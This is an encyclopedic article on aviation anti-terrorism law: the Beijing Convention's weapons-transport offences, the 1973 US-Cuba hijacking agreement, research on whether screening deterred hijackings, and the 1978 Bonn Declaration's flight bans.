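| Nuclear source material, special fissionable material, or equipment or material specially designed for processing, using or producing the latter | Knew that it was meant for a nuclear explosive, or for nuclear work outside the inspection agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes |
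| Equipment, materials, software or related technology that "significantly contributes" to designing, making or delivering a BCN weapon | Intended that it would be used for that purpose, and had no lawful authorisation | Yes |

A mining company that flies explosives to a quarry commits no offence under the treaty, and neither does an airline that unknowingly carries explosives for a terrorist group. The treaty sets no quantity limits, requires no licence and does not regulate how manufacturers make or mark explosives. Prosecutors can therefore use it to bring charges once investigators have evidence of a plot, but it does not help cargo inspectors find the explosives.

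Prosecutors need not show that the carrier knew of any planned attack under the rule on weapons, which makes it look stricter, but the definition of a weapon partly depends on purpose. A toxic chemical does not count as a chemical weapon if it is intended for industry, farming, medicine or another peaceful use, and a biological agent counts as a weapon only if its type and quantity have no peaceful justification.

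People who transport dual-use equipment get the most protection from criminal liability. Suppose a freight agent books a fermenter, a tank in which vaccine makers grow bacteria, on a flight to a buyer who secretly plans to make a biological weapon. The agent is not guilty if he knows nothing of the plan or merely suspects it. If he knows of the plan but cares only about his fee, his guilt is less clear, because some legal systems treat knowledge that a result is practically certain as intention, while others require that he wanted the weapon made. He might instead be guilty of knowingly contributing to a group's crime, if his country chose to adopt that offence.

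The reference to software is also limited, because it covers only software transported on board an aircraft. An engineer who flies with weapon-design software on a laptop may commit the offence, but he does not commit it by sending the same file over the internet.

The exemption covers activities involving a state party, including those of companies it has authorised. Transporting nuclear material or dual-use goods is not an offence if it is consistent with that state's rights and duties under a multilateral non-proliferation treaty it has joined. The Beijing Convention lists three such treaties: the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons. France is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so a French contractor can fly parts for the country's nuclear arsenal on a civil cargo aircraft without committing the offence.

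India also has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. If an Indian company flew uranium to a military plant outside international inspection, it could not rely on that treaty for an exemption. The Legal Committee was still debating the exemption in September 2009, when the draft referred only to the NPT. The final version refers instead to "the applicable multilateral non-proliferation treaty", but states outside the NPT still cannot use it for nuclear material. The drafters also added "without lawful authorization" to the dual-use offence, which may help a country that licenses its own exporters.

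Separate clauses exclude most military activity from the convention. It does not apply to aircraft in military, customs or police service. It also leaves the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict, and of a state's military forces on official duty, to other international law. An air force can therefore fly a nuclear warhead on its own aircraft without needing the exemption.

### Objections and the states that stayed out

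The Beijing conference did not reach consensus. According to ICAO (2010), its main committee approved the Convention with 55 votes in favour and 14 "not in favour", and the Protocol with 57 in favour and 13 not. The Protocol met almost as much resistance even though, unlike the Convention, it contains no offences of transporting weapons or dual-use goods, so those offences probably do not explain most of the opposition. The exclusion for military forces, which is in both texts, may have mattered more.

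India's later choices do suggest a specific objection to the Convention. It signed the Protocol at Beijing and ratified it in 2019, but it has neither signed nor joined the Convention, according to ICAO's lists of parties, *Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Relating to International Civil Aviation* and *Protocol Supplementary to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure*. The nuclear exemption is the most likely reason. Pakistan and Israel, the other nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT, are on neither list. However, Saudi Arabia, which is in the NPT, has also joined only the Protocol, so a state can have other reasons.

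Russia joined both treaties in 2022 but narrowed the dual-use offence with a reservation, a statement by which a state limits what it accepts. It will apply the offence only to goods and technology covered by its international agreements, by export-control arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or by its own control lists. Russia gave no reason in the reservation, which replaces an open-ended test, whether something "significantly contributes" to a weapon, with lists that an exporter can check. This makes the law more predictable, but new technology is not covered until someone adds it to a list.

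Other states qualified the duty to cooperate. Turkey declared that joining did not oblige it to deal with countries with which it has no diplomatic relations. Cyprus, one of those countries, called the declaration contrary to the treaty's purpose and therefore invalid. Singapore said its authorities may decide not to prosecute a suspect they are dealing with under national security and preventive detention laws.

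The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 2018 and the Convention on 1 July 2018, each after 22 states had joined. ICAO lists 57 parties to the Protocol and 56 to the Convention, most recently the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. In September 2026 Onuma and Salazar said that fewer than a third of ICAO's 193 members had ratified the two texts. China, Russia, France and Germany are parties to both. The United States, Britain, Australia, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Spain have signed both but ratified neither. Canada, Japan and Italy have not signed either.

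For these countries the treaties of 1970, 1971 and 1988 still apply, and most terrorist attacks on aircraft remain crimes under them. Some of the Beijing improvements also exist in other treaties. The 1997 UN treaty on terrorist bombings, for example, already bars its parties from refusing on political grounds to extradite a suspected bomber. The Beijing Convention makes more difference for newer kinds of attack. If a hacker endangers airliners by corrupting navigation data and then flees to Canada, the Beijing Convention would require Canada to be able to try him even if it has no other link to the crime, while the Montreal Convention does not.

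## The 1973 US–Cuba agreement and the evidence on what ended the hijackings

The Hague Convention was of little use against hijackers who reached Cuba, because Cuba had not joined it. The United States had to deal with Cuba directly, although the two countries had broken off diplomatic relations in 1961. They reached an agreement on 15 February 1973. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted 124 successful and failed hijackings of US airliners from 1968 to 1972, and only one in 1973. The agreement could explain the drop, but so could the weapons searches of all passengers that US airlines had begun six weeks before it took effect.

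### How the two governments reached an agreement

In the first years after Fidel Castro took power, most hijackers in the region flew from Cuba to the United States. Between April 1959 and the summer of 1961 they took twelve Cuban aircraft, mostly to Miami. *Plane hijackings between Cuba and the United States*, a history, reports that American officials gave them asylum, even in one case where they had murdered a guard on board. In the summer of 1961, after the first diversions of American aircraft to Cuba, Havana proposed that each country return the other's aircraft and boats, along with the people who had taken them. Washington agreed to return only the aircraft and boats.

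In December 1968 the United States reversed its position and proposed that each country return hijackers of commercial aircraft. Cuba replied that it could not do so "under present circumstances". Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from the President's Assistant For National Security Affairs*, warned Nixon that the history might be embarrassing, because in 1961 the United States had "refused to consider essentially the same proposal".

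Cuba then acted unilaterally with Law 1226, dated 16 September 1969, which provided for the prosecution or extradition of people who hijacked aircraft or ships. Cuba would extradite them only to countries that had signed a reciprocal bilateral treaty with it, and it kept the right to grant asylum. The law also covered people who entered or left Cuba illegally, including those who climbed the fence into the American naval base at Guantánamo. In *Memorandum From Viron P. Vaky of the National Security Council Staff*, Vaky saw few real concessions in the law, though he thought the publicity might deter some hijackers.

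The United States sent Cuba a draft agreement in July 1970. It covered only hijackers of aircraft and ships. Each side would return them on request but could keep its own citizens and anyone to whom it granted asylum. These exceptions applied to both sides but would have affected them unequally. Most people who hijacked aircraft to Cuba were American citizens, so Cuba could refuse to return them only by granting asylum, while Washington expected most hijackers from Cuba to qualify for asylum in the United States. Castro had already said that governments wanting an agreement must accept the Cuban law "without removing a single comma", according to a memorandum by Secretary of State William Rogers, which Kissinger forwarded to Nixon in June 1970 with his own *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. *Memorandum from Arnold Nachmanoff of the National Security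 Council Staff* (Nachmanoff, 1970) reproduces Cuba's September reply that it would accept no agreement that left out any of the law's offences.

Washington could not accept leaving Cuba without permission as an offence. Feldman's *Memorandum from the Assistant Legal Adviser for Inter-American Affairs* describes how State Department officials explained to senators that no American extradition treaty recognised such a crime and that leaving one's country was a human right. Senator Fulbright, who chaired the committee, suggested that the Hague Convention would be meaningless without Cuba.

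A hijacking that neither government wanted to be associated with broke the deadlock. On 10 November 1972, three fugitives seized a Southern Airways DC-9 with 31 people on board after it left Birmingham, Alabama. They demanded $10 million, received $2 million, shot and wounded the co-pilot, and threatened to crash the aircraft into the nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Cuba arrested them when they landed in Havana, and it announced that it was willing to negotiate.

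Swiss diplomats, who represented American interests in Havana, held the first meeting with Cuban officials on 25 November. Cuba proposed a draft, and the United States replied with its own. Meyer's *Information Memorandum from Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs* relays a Swiss report that by 20 December Cuba's deputy foreign minister no longer thought the differences insurmountable. His lawyers were still considering whether a country should be free to choose between returning a hijacker and prosecuting him. The Swiss ambassador assured the minister that Washington would not ask Cuba to change its laws.

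The United States and Cuba concluded the agreement through intermediaries, without signing a joint document. On 15 February 1973, Secretary of State Rogers exchanged notes in Washington with the Czechoslovak embassy, which represented Cuba there, while Cuba's foreign minister exchanged notes in Havana with the Swiss ambassador. The agreement took effect that day, with no wait for ratification.

### What the agreement required

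The agreement appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974). Under its first article, anyone who "seizes, removes, appropriates or diverts" an aircraft or vessel registered in one country and brings it to the other has committed an offence. The country where the hijacker arrives must either return him for trial or try him in its own courts for whichever offence carries the heaviest penalty in the circumstances. This goes further than the Hague Convention, under which prosecutors may decide not to charge. If the country's law does not cover what the hijacker did, the country must return him unless the offence is minor. It must also let the passengers, crew and aircraft travel on, and give back any ransom.

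The second article requires each country to try, "with a view to severe punishment", anyone who plans or joins an armed expedition from its territory to attack the other's territory, or aircraft and vessels travelling to or from it. Cuba wanted this because exile groups based in the United States were attacking Cuban targets.

The third article required each country to apply its own immigration, health and customs laws strictly to citizens of the other who arrived illegally. This was the only part of Cuba's demand about illegal departures that remained in the agreement. A Cuban who sailed to Florida might have broken American entry rules, but the United States did not have to treat his departure from Cuba as a crime.

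The fourth article lets the country where a hijacker lands consider mitigating circumstances if he was wanted for strictly political reasons, was in "real and imminent danger of death" and had no other viable way out. He must not have injured anyone or extorted money. The hijacker in the earlier example, who was escaping a dictatorship and hurt nobody, would qualify only if he also faced death at home. Vallimarescu (1973), in *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff*, told the White House that the article left room for asylum. It mentions only mitigation, however, so one could also read it as allowing a lighter sentence but not exemption from trial.

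Both sides had made concessions. Vallimarescu wrote that earlier talks had failed because Cuba wanted the return of illegal exiles, including those already in the United States, and a ban on attacks by émigré groups. Cuba got the ban but dropped its demand for the exiles' return, since the agreement applies only to acts committed "hereafter". The United States accepted that hijackers who reached Florida were as guilty as those who reached Havana. It also accepted rules on boats, although Rogers had written in 1969 that Washington would not want to get involved with people who stole a raft to escape persecution.

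### Cubana flight 455 and the end of the agreement

The agreement was meant to run for five years but lasted a little over four. In April 1976, attackers with a machine gun killed a Cuban fisherman in the Straits of Florida, and Cuban exiles in Miami claimed responsibility. Castro said he would end the agreement if such attacks continued and the attackers went unpunished, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Threat to U.S.-Cuba agreement*.

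That August, Cuba complained about four cases in which Cubans had stolen boats to reach the United States. The State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy* (1976) offered to return two dinghies that the coast guard had recovered, but refused to punish anyone. It argued that the other two boats had never entered American waters and that nobody had used firearms or threats. But the agreement's first article covers anyone who "removes" or "appropriates" a vessel, even without force. Cuba therefore had a fair case over the dinghies if they were registered vessels.

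On 6 October 1976 a bomb brought down Cubana flight 455 off Barbados. Louise Martin, reporting from Havana at the time, listed the dead as 57 Cubans (including the Cuban fencing team), 11 Guyanese and 5 North Koreans. On 15 October Castro told a crowd of more than a million that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had taken part in the bombing, and he gave the required six months' notice to end the agreement. The State Department, in a second message to the Swiss embassy, called the decision "unjustified and arbitrary" and denied any US involvement in the bombing.

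An informant claimed that the plotters did part of their planning in Caracas, according to declassified FBI reports quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day* (2024), a blog post. The informant said Luis Posada Carriles, a Cuban exile who had worked with the CIA, was present. If the plotting took place entirely in Venezuela, the United States had not broken the second article, which covers only people who conspire or prepare an attack while on its territory. Castro had a stronger case under that article when he complained about the attacks on fishing boats, because the exiles who claimed responsibility for the April killing were in Miami.

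The agreement lapsed on 15 April 1977, but some cooperation continued. In an opinion column, *Stolen flights. "Hands up" again? (II)*, the Cuban political scientist Hernández (2022) describes an unwritten "common order", respected by both sides, under which American authorities keep aircraft and boats from Florida out of Cuban airspace and waters. He is much more critical of how the United States treated hijackers from Cuba. By his count, they took about ten aircraft and many boats in the 1990s, and some found refuge in the United States.

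### Passenger screening

In his 1969 memorandum to Nixon, Rogers reported "very limited possibilities" of stopping hijackers before they boarded. But in 1970 airlines began using weapon detectors on passengers who matched a profile of about a dozen traits. The published traits included being a man between 15 and 55, paying in cash and buying a one-way ticket. Late that year, armed air marshals began travelling on selected flights, and their number peaked at about 1,200.

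The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered tighter screening in January 1972 but let airlines choose among several methods. In August it told them to search everyone who matched the profile. From 5 January 1973 airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage electronically, and from 5 February police officers had to stand at every checkpoint during boarding.

### What Landes found

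Landes assumed that hijackers weigh risks and rewards like other offenders. In the simplest version, a person attempts a hijacking if *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × loss, where *p* is his estimate of the chance of success. A higher chance of capture lowers *p*, and a longer prison sentence increases the loss.

Landes studied 143 hijackings of US airliners between 1961 and September 1976. The proportion of hijackers caught within a year was 0.80 in 1961–65, fell to 0.15 in 1968, and rose steadily to 0.60 in 1972. From 1973 the authorities caught all of them. Landes found that hijackings were rarer when the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture, or the length of sentences was greater. He measured frequency both by the number of hijackings per quarter and by the number of days and flights between hijackings. He estimated that if the capture rate had been 0.8 throughout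 1968–72, instead of averaging 0.45, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer hijackings.

The data were limited. About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no capture rate, so Landes estimated the missing rates with a separate regression. One objection is that many hijackers were mentally ill and would not have weighed the consequences. Landes replied that courts sent 15 of 60 captured hijackers to mental institutions before 1973 and 2 of 12 afterwards. If tougher measures had deterred only the sane, that proportion should have risen, but it fell, although twelve cases are too few to be conclusive.

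To estimate the effect of screening, he fitted his equations to data from before 1973 and projected them forward. He estimated that without universal screening, and with no further rise in the capture rate, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by September 1976 than the 11 that occurred, though his conclusion gives the top of the range as 67. The projection uses a capture rate of 0.81 for 1972, not the 0.60 he reports elsewhere. This makes his estimate more conservative, because a lower rate would have produced a higher forecast.

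Screening cost about $270 million over the period, or $194 million after subtracting savings on air marshals and other federal security staff. Landes put the cost per hijacking deterred at $3.24 million to $9.25 million, and one can work backwards from those figures to the number of hijackings:

- $194.24 million ÷ $3.24 million is about 60, if screening deserves credit for the whole reduction at the top of his range.
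- $194.24 million ÷ $4.74 million is about 41, the bottom of that range.
- $194.24 million ÷ $9.25 million is about 21, if the agreement with Cuba deserves credit for every hijacking deterred by the higher risk of capture once a hijacking was under way.

Landes thought the last assumption overstated the agreement's effect. Screening also made capture on board more likely, because a hijacker who had passed through a detector was probably bluffing about his weapon. And hijackers had been losing interest in Cuba before 1973. In 1969, 96 per cent tried to go there, but in 1972 only 25 per cent did, partly because some had come home and described how Cuba treated them.

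His figures allow a rough estimate of the agreement's share. He attributes about 55 per cent of the reduction in hijackings to the risk of being caught before boarding, which leaves 45 per cent for the risk of capture afterwards. If only a quarter of hijackers would have headed for Cuba, the agreement explains at most a quarter of that 45 per cent, which is about 11 per cent of the total reduction, or five to seven fewer hijackings in nearly four years.

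Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger and reduced the probability that any given flight would be hijacked by between 1.2 and 3.4 in a million. The cost divided by the reduction in risk is between $77,000 and $219,000, so screening was worth the money only if passengers would each have valued avoiding a hijacking at that much or more. This calculation leaves out the time passengers spent in queues, for which Landes had no data.

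### Separating measures introduced together

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used a larger, worldwide dataset. They compiled records of 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 826 best-documented cases, all before 1986. Their model estimates the hazard of a new hijacking, which is roughly the chance that the next attempt comes on a given day if it has not come already.

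The hazard of hijacking fell sharply after early February 1973. Converted into percentages, the study's coefficients imply a drop of about 80 per cent for flights leaving US airports, 62 per cent for flights diverted to Cuba and 48 per cent for flights from other countries. Universal screening, police at checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba all began within six weeks of one another, so the study combined them into a single variable, which cannot show which one was responsible. The data include only two hijackings from US airports in all of 1973, too few to separate the measures by comparing the weeks between them.

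Hijackings also fell substantially on routes that had nothing to do with the agreement. It could not have affected a flight from Colombia to Venezuela, for example, but airports around the world were gradually installing metal detectors. This suggests that screening did more than the agreement to reduce hijackings.

The study also credits a Cuban law against hijacking, which was associated with about a third fewer diversions to Cuba. But Dugan and colleagues date the law, Law 1226, to October 1970, thirteen months after it was enacted. American air marshals started work in the last quarter of 1970, so the estimate may partly reflect their effect. The study also finds that hijackings fell on foreign flights but not on American ones after the FAA's order of January 1972, even though the order applied only at US airports. That result may also reflect other changes around the same time.

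Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. The evidence for this difference is weak. They estimate that terrorist hijackings fell too, by about 47 per cent, but with only 123 cases the margin of error runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a slight rise. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

Screening did not permanently end hijacking from US airports. The same data show 20 attempts in 1980 and 21 in 1983, when screening was still in force but the agreement with Cuba had lapsed. The agreement may have mattered more than Landes's figures suggest. The attempts may equally reflect new reasons for going to Cuba, since 1980 was the year of the Mariel boatlift, a mass departure of Cubans to Florida.

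### Was hijacking a fad?

More than three-quarters of the world's hijackings between 1961 and 1976 took place from 1968 to 1972, and some observers concluded that hijacking was a fashion that would have passed anyway. Landes objected that this explains nothing if the only evidence for the fashion is the number of hijackings, so he used hijackings outside the United States as an independent measure. He estimated that halving foreign hijackings in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19 per cent, far less than the effect he found for a higher capture rate. If the link between American hijackings and American capture rates and sentences were a coincidence, those rates and sentences should also have appeared to explain foreign hijackings, but he found that they did not.

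The decline in hijackings may still be partly the end of a fad. In Landes's totals, hijackings outside the United States fell from about 35 a year in 1968–72 to about 15 a year afterwards, a drop of 57 per cent, while American hijackings fell by 88 per cent. Some of the foreign decline must also be due to metal detectors, but hijacking was clearly becoming less common in many places at once.

Some hijacking had declined for other reasons before 1973. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper collected $200,000 and parachuted from an airliner, and nobody ever found him. Seventeen others tried to copy him and all failed. Courts sentenced those who went to prison to an average of 43 years, and manufacturers modified the rear doors so that they would not open in flight. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972.

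The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Dugan and colleagues summarise a 1986 study by Holden, who found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to an average of two more attempts, and each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75. Failed hijackings led to none. On those figures, ransom hijackings multiply only while more than half of them succeed. A measure that makes most attempts fail would therefore also end the spread of hijacking by imitation, and hijackings could fall by much more than the number it stopped directly.

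### Whether treaties had a measurable effect

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) reviewed more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a measure with reasonable rigour. The best-supported finding was that metal detectors reduced hijackings. Research on harsher punishment for hijackers was very limited and showed no clear effect, although Landes had found one. The review also found no evidence that UN resolutions reduced terrorism unless metal detectors accompanied them.

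Attackers may also have switched methods. After airport security increased, there were on average about six fewer hijackings per period but nearly seven more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and kidnappings, according to the review's results as reported by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes. The combined effect was not statistically significant, but it counts the hijacking of an airliner with a hundred passengers the same as one kidnapping, so it does not show that screening failed to save lives.

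Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, tested the effect of treaties directly and found that international agreements had "no discernible impacts on terrorism". Metal detectors, by contrast, reduced hijackings, though other hostage-taking increased. The result counts against the view that the treaties of 1970 and 1971 deterred attacks by themselves, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. States joined those treaties one by one over many years, so any loss of refuges for hijackers would have been gradual, and a gradual effect is hard to detect in counts of attacks. The treaties were also meant to ensure that some court could try an attacker, which such counts do not measure.

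The study attributes the result to governments' incentive to break their promises. A state that lets a hijacker go may avoid reprisals from his group, while the risk of further hijackings falls mostly on other countries. Cuba prosecuted or returned hijackers only once it had its own reasons to stop the hijackings.

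## The 1978 Bonn Declaration and flight bans on states that shelter hijackers

The Hague Convention set no penalty for governments that let hijackers go free, so the most obvious response for other governments was to stop flights to those countries. The United States tried for three years to put such bans into a treaty, until meetings in Rome in 1973 ended without one. In the 1978 Bonn Declaration, the leaders of seven governments announced that they would impose the bans themselves, which they did once, against Afghanistan.

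### The attempt to agree on sanctions by treaty

Some of the first opponents were American allies. *Briefing Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Stevenson)*, written before the ICAO Council's special session in 1970, reported that France and West Germany opposed the American proposal because of their relations with the Near East. Irwin, surveying the options for Nixon soon afterwards, counted West Germany, Britain and Japan among the states that favoured joint enforcement in theory but did not want to bear the cost. He also saw little hope in the UN Security Council, which could order mandatory sanctions only if it found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Few governments would describe a hijacking that way, and any of the five permanent members could veto the decision.

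The United States tried again in 1972, this time with Canada. They proposed that states jointly determine whether a government had failed in its duties over a hijacking, and suspend air services to it if it still did not act. The Soviet Union, Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia voted against the American resolution in the ICAO Council, but the Council set up a subcommittee to draft a sanctions treaty, according to JTA's *ICAO Acting on Sanctions Against Nations Harboring Air Pirates*. The Council later voted 17 to 1 to hold a diplomatic conference, with Egypt opposed and eight members abstaining, including France and the Soviet Union, as JTA's *U.S. Hails ICAO for Adopting Proposal to Combat Skyjacking* reports. The United States was also considering a secondary boycott to penalise those who kept up air links with the offending state.

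ICAO's Legal Committee removed most of this in January 1973. Delegates from 58 countries accepted that states might receive recommendations, but they ruled out both ICAO investigations of alleged offenders and joint action against them (JTA, *U.S. Disappointed with ICAO for Rejecting Air Terror Resolution*, 1973). One objection was that a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it, and those were the states the Americans most wanted to reach. The committee instead forwarded four other proposals, including one from Nordic countries to set up a fact-finding procedure for when a state broke the Tokyo, Hague or Montreal Convention (JTA, *ICAO Fails to Adopt Measure Against International Skyjacking*).

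From 28 August to 21 September 1973, a diplomatic conference in Rome considered new treaties and protocols, while an extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly met there to consider amending the Chicago Convention. Britain and Switzerland wanted an amendment under which member states would refuse overflight to the airline of any state that did not act in line with the Hague and Montreal Conventions. According to ICAO's list of working papers, France was an original co-sponsor, but the revised text of 12 September names only Britain and Switzerland.

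The Assembly rejected the proposal by 39 votes to 25, with 18 abstentions. The British government told Parliament that opponents had argued that only the Security Council could authorise collective sanctions (Hansard, 1978). Delegates also doubted that the scheme would work, asking how a state could appeal, what would happen to a state with no airline, and how the rule would apply to multinational carriers. If Denmark sheltered a hijacker, for example, a ban on Scandinavian Airlines would also punish Norway and Sweden, the airline's other home countries.

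The Chicago Convention gives airlines less protection than these objections may suggest. Under Article 6, a scheduled international service needs the permission of every state it enters or flies over. Article 5 gives charters and other unscheduled flights more freedom. Article 87 requires member states to close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute under the treaty. But governments had exchanged permissions for scheduled services through hundreds of bilateral agreements, and many had granted each other overflight rights in a separate 1944 agreement. A state that cut off flights might be breaking those agreements. An amendment to the Convention would have given it a legal justification, which is presumably why the British and Swiss sought one.

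In August 1973, Israeli fighters had forced down a Lebanese airliner in a search for Palestinian leaders, and the Rome meeting condemned Israel by 87 votes to 1. JTA's *ICAO Convention Condemns Israel by Vote of 87-1 for Interception* reports a belief in Jerusalem that Arab delegations had tried and failed to get sanctions against Israel. Any standing procedure for punishing states would probably have become part of the Arab-Israeli conflict at once. The Rome meetings produced no amendment, convention or protocol, only a general resolution, which ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973) reproduces.

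### What the seven leaders announced

The idea returned in July 1978 at the Bonn summit of the Group of Seven (G7): the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada. The G7 met to discuss economics, and neither the German nor the American preparatory papers mentioned terrorism. The leaders settled the declaration's wording over lunch. *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism* (Blumenau, 2016) traces the proposal to Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, with support from Pierre Trudeau of Canada. The previous autumn, Japan had been criticised abroad for giving in to the demands of Japanese Red Army hijackers. A few weeks after that hijacking, other hijackers took a Lufthansa airliner to Mogadishu, where German commandos freed the hostages.

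The one-paragraph declaration, reproduced in the G7 Information Centre's *Statement on Air-Hijacking* (1978), applies when a country refuses to extradite or prosecute hijackers, or does not return the aircraft. The seven governments would then "take immediate action to cease all flights to that country". They would also "initiate action" to halt all incoming flights from that country, and incoming flights from anywhere by its airlines.

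If state B let a hijacker stay and refused to try him, Lufthansa would stop flying from Frankfurt to B's capital, and no airline could fly from B's capital to Frankfurt. B's national airline could not avoid the ban by starting its Frankfurt flight in Istanbul. But a passenger could still fly from B to Istanbul on one airline and then to Frankfurt on another.

Blumenau found that the seven governments regarded the declaration as a "statement of aspiration". It was not a treaty, so none of them had a legal duty to carry it out. Its force was commercial, since the G7 countries accounted for about 70 per cent of airline passengers outside the communist world. President Carter later wrote that the leaders had aimed it at Libya and that Muammar Gaddafi immediately stopped helping hijackers. Blumenau found nothing in the German, British or American archives to support either claim.

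The declaration also left many questions open. Before officials met in August to work out the details, British diplomats listed difficulties in the FCO's *Questions Arising Out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking* (1978). They asked whether the seven should act against a country that merely refuelled a hijacked aircraft, whether governments should act individually or together, and what should happen if a country prosecuted a hijacker but gave him "an absurdly small sentence". Irwin had already described such a case, in which a Frenchman hijacked a TWA airliner to Beirut in 1970 and served nine months. Irwin acknowledged that western European courts were also lenient with hijackers from eastern Europe.

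### Why the declaration gained little support

In August 1978, officials from the seven countries agreed that the declaration would take effect immediately and cover all hijackings, and they set up a contact group for emergencies. France said that it would need to amend its bilateral air agreements before it could lawfully stop flights. The other six did not take this position, but the West German foreign ministry calculated that full implementation would mean changing 80 treaties, each with parliamentary approval, and would take at least eight years.

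France also feared that its airline would lose business. According to Blumenau, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and the Scandinavian countries stayed out for the same reason. He adds that smaller European states resented a policy the large economies had written without them. By May 1979 only 14 other countries had publicly adhered to the declaration, although the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had predicted a "snowball effect". Eight of the 14 were in Latin America, and Iceland and Portugal were the only European countries.

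The seven governments stopped recruiting other countries that summer. Officials took comfort that no country had objected to the threat of a boycott, although Tanzania and Nigeria had openly opposed the declaration. In Tokyo the leaders said they had agreed on procedures and that enforcement had not been necessary "to date", according to the G7 Information Centre's *Press Release on Airhijacking* (1979). In Venice in June 1980 they implied that the declaration had helped to reduce hijackings, but Blumenau found no evidence that it had.

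### Afghanistan and the end of Ariana's flights

In March 1981, armed opponents of Pakistan's military government hijacked a Pakistan International Airlines aircraft to Kabul. They killed a Pakistani diplomat on board, then moved the aircraft to Damascus, where they exchanged the remaining hostages for more than fifty prisoners. Afghanistan, whose government depended on Soviet troops, later gave the hijackers refuge.

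The G7 leaders responded at their Ottawa summit on 20 July, in a statement reproduced by the Reagan Library (1981). They said Afghanistan had put itself in "flagrant breach" of the Hague Convention, which it had joined, by its conduct during the hijacking and by sheltering the hijackers. They proposed to suspend all flights to and from the country unless it "immediately" took steps to comply.

Afghanistan did not comply. On 30 November 1981, Britain, France and West Germany gave notice that they were ending their air services agreements with it. Hansard records that when members of Parliament asked in December why Britain had decided to cut air links, a minister referred them to an answer given on 30 November. The agreements required a year's notice, so the national airline, Ariana, could keep its rights to fly to the three countries until the end of November 1982, some twenty months after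 the hijacking.

This procedure partly answered the French objection of 1978. Each agreement already allowed either side to withdraw, so the governments did not need to amend their agreements or claim a special right to break them. But a threat of "immediate action" is much weaker if the target can keep flying for another year.

The ban cost the seven very little because flights to Afghanistan were a tiny part of Western airlines' business. Blumenau argues that it was also a convenient way to strike at Moscow. The ban did not affect flights between Kabul and the Soviet Union, the connection the Afghan government depended on most. Afghanistan did not surrender the hijackers to Pakistan.

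### South Africa, Libya and Syria

The threat worked better against South Africa. In November 1981, mercenaries failed to overthrow the government of the Seychelles and escaped to Durban in a hijacked Air India aircraft. South Africa charged five of them on 2 December and released most of the others. A British member of Parliament called for an end to air services with South Africa. The British government replied that the case was still under investigation and that prosecutors could bring further charges, according to Hansard (1981).

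The Seychelles and the United States threatened to invoke the Bonn Declaration, and South Africa then put the hijackers on trial. Blumenau calls the Afghan and South African cases equally marginal. That is fair for Afghanistan, but Western airlines had much more to lose in South Africa, and the Reagan administration was usually reluctant to impose sanctions on the country. The South African government also had good reasons to comply, because trying the mercenaries was a small concession to protect its air links, and their release made it look complicit in the coup.

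Libya and Syria never faced a ban under the declaration. When a member of Parliament proposed one in April 1986, the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, answered that Britain considered suspending flights only when a state failed to observe the hijacking conventions (Hansard, 1986). A government could therefore arm and train terrorists without triggering a ban, as long as it did not shelter hijackers or keep hijacked aircraft.

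The following year in Venice, the leaders extended the commitment to states that refused to extradite or prosecute people who had committed offences under the Montreal Convention, such as bombing an aircraft, according to the G7 Information Centre. But the Security Council, not the G7, later banned flights to Libya after Lockerbie and imposed sanctions on Ariana in 1999, when the Taliban controlled the airline. Those measures had the authority that opponents at Rome had insisted on. UN News' *With Taliban out, Security Council lifts sanctions against Ariana Afghan Airlines* reports that the Council ended the Ariana sanctions once the Taliban had lost power.

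### Whether a small group could enforce the rule

The seven had one clear advantage over ICAO, which was that they did not need the votes of the Soviet Union, the Arab states or anyone else who might one day be a target. However, the effect of a ban depends on their share of flights to the country they want to punish, not on their 70 per cent share of passengers. Irwin pointed out that in 1970 the United States had no direct air service to Jordan, while Dutch, Soviet, Italian and Arab airlines all flew there. So many foreign airlines served Beirut that a ban would have to be widespread to have any effect. Syria could even retaliate, because it let American aircraft cross its airspace only if they also provided some service to Damascus, and Pan Am needed the overflight for its round-the-world route.

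A ban by a few countries also gives business to the airlines that keep flying. In 1972 the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that success depended on "collective application by the international community" (Hansard, *International Piracy and Terrorism*). The states with the most valuable routes had the most to lose by going first, so the seven's choice of Afghanistan is unsurprising.

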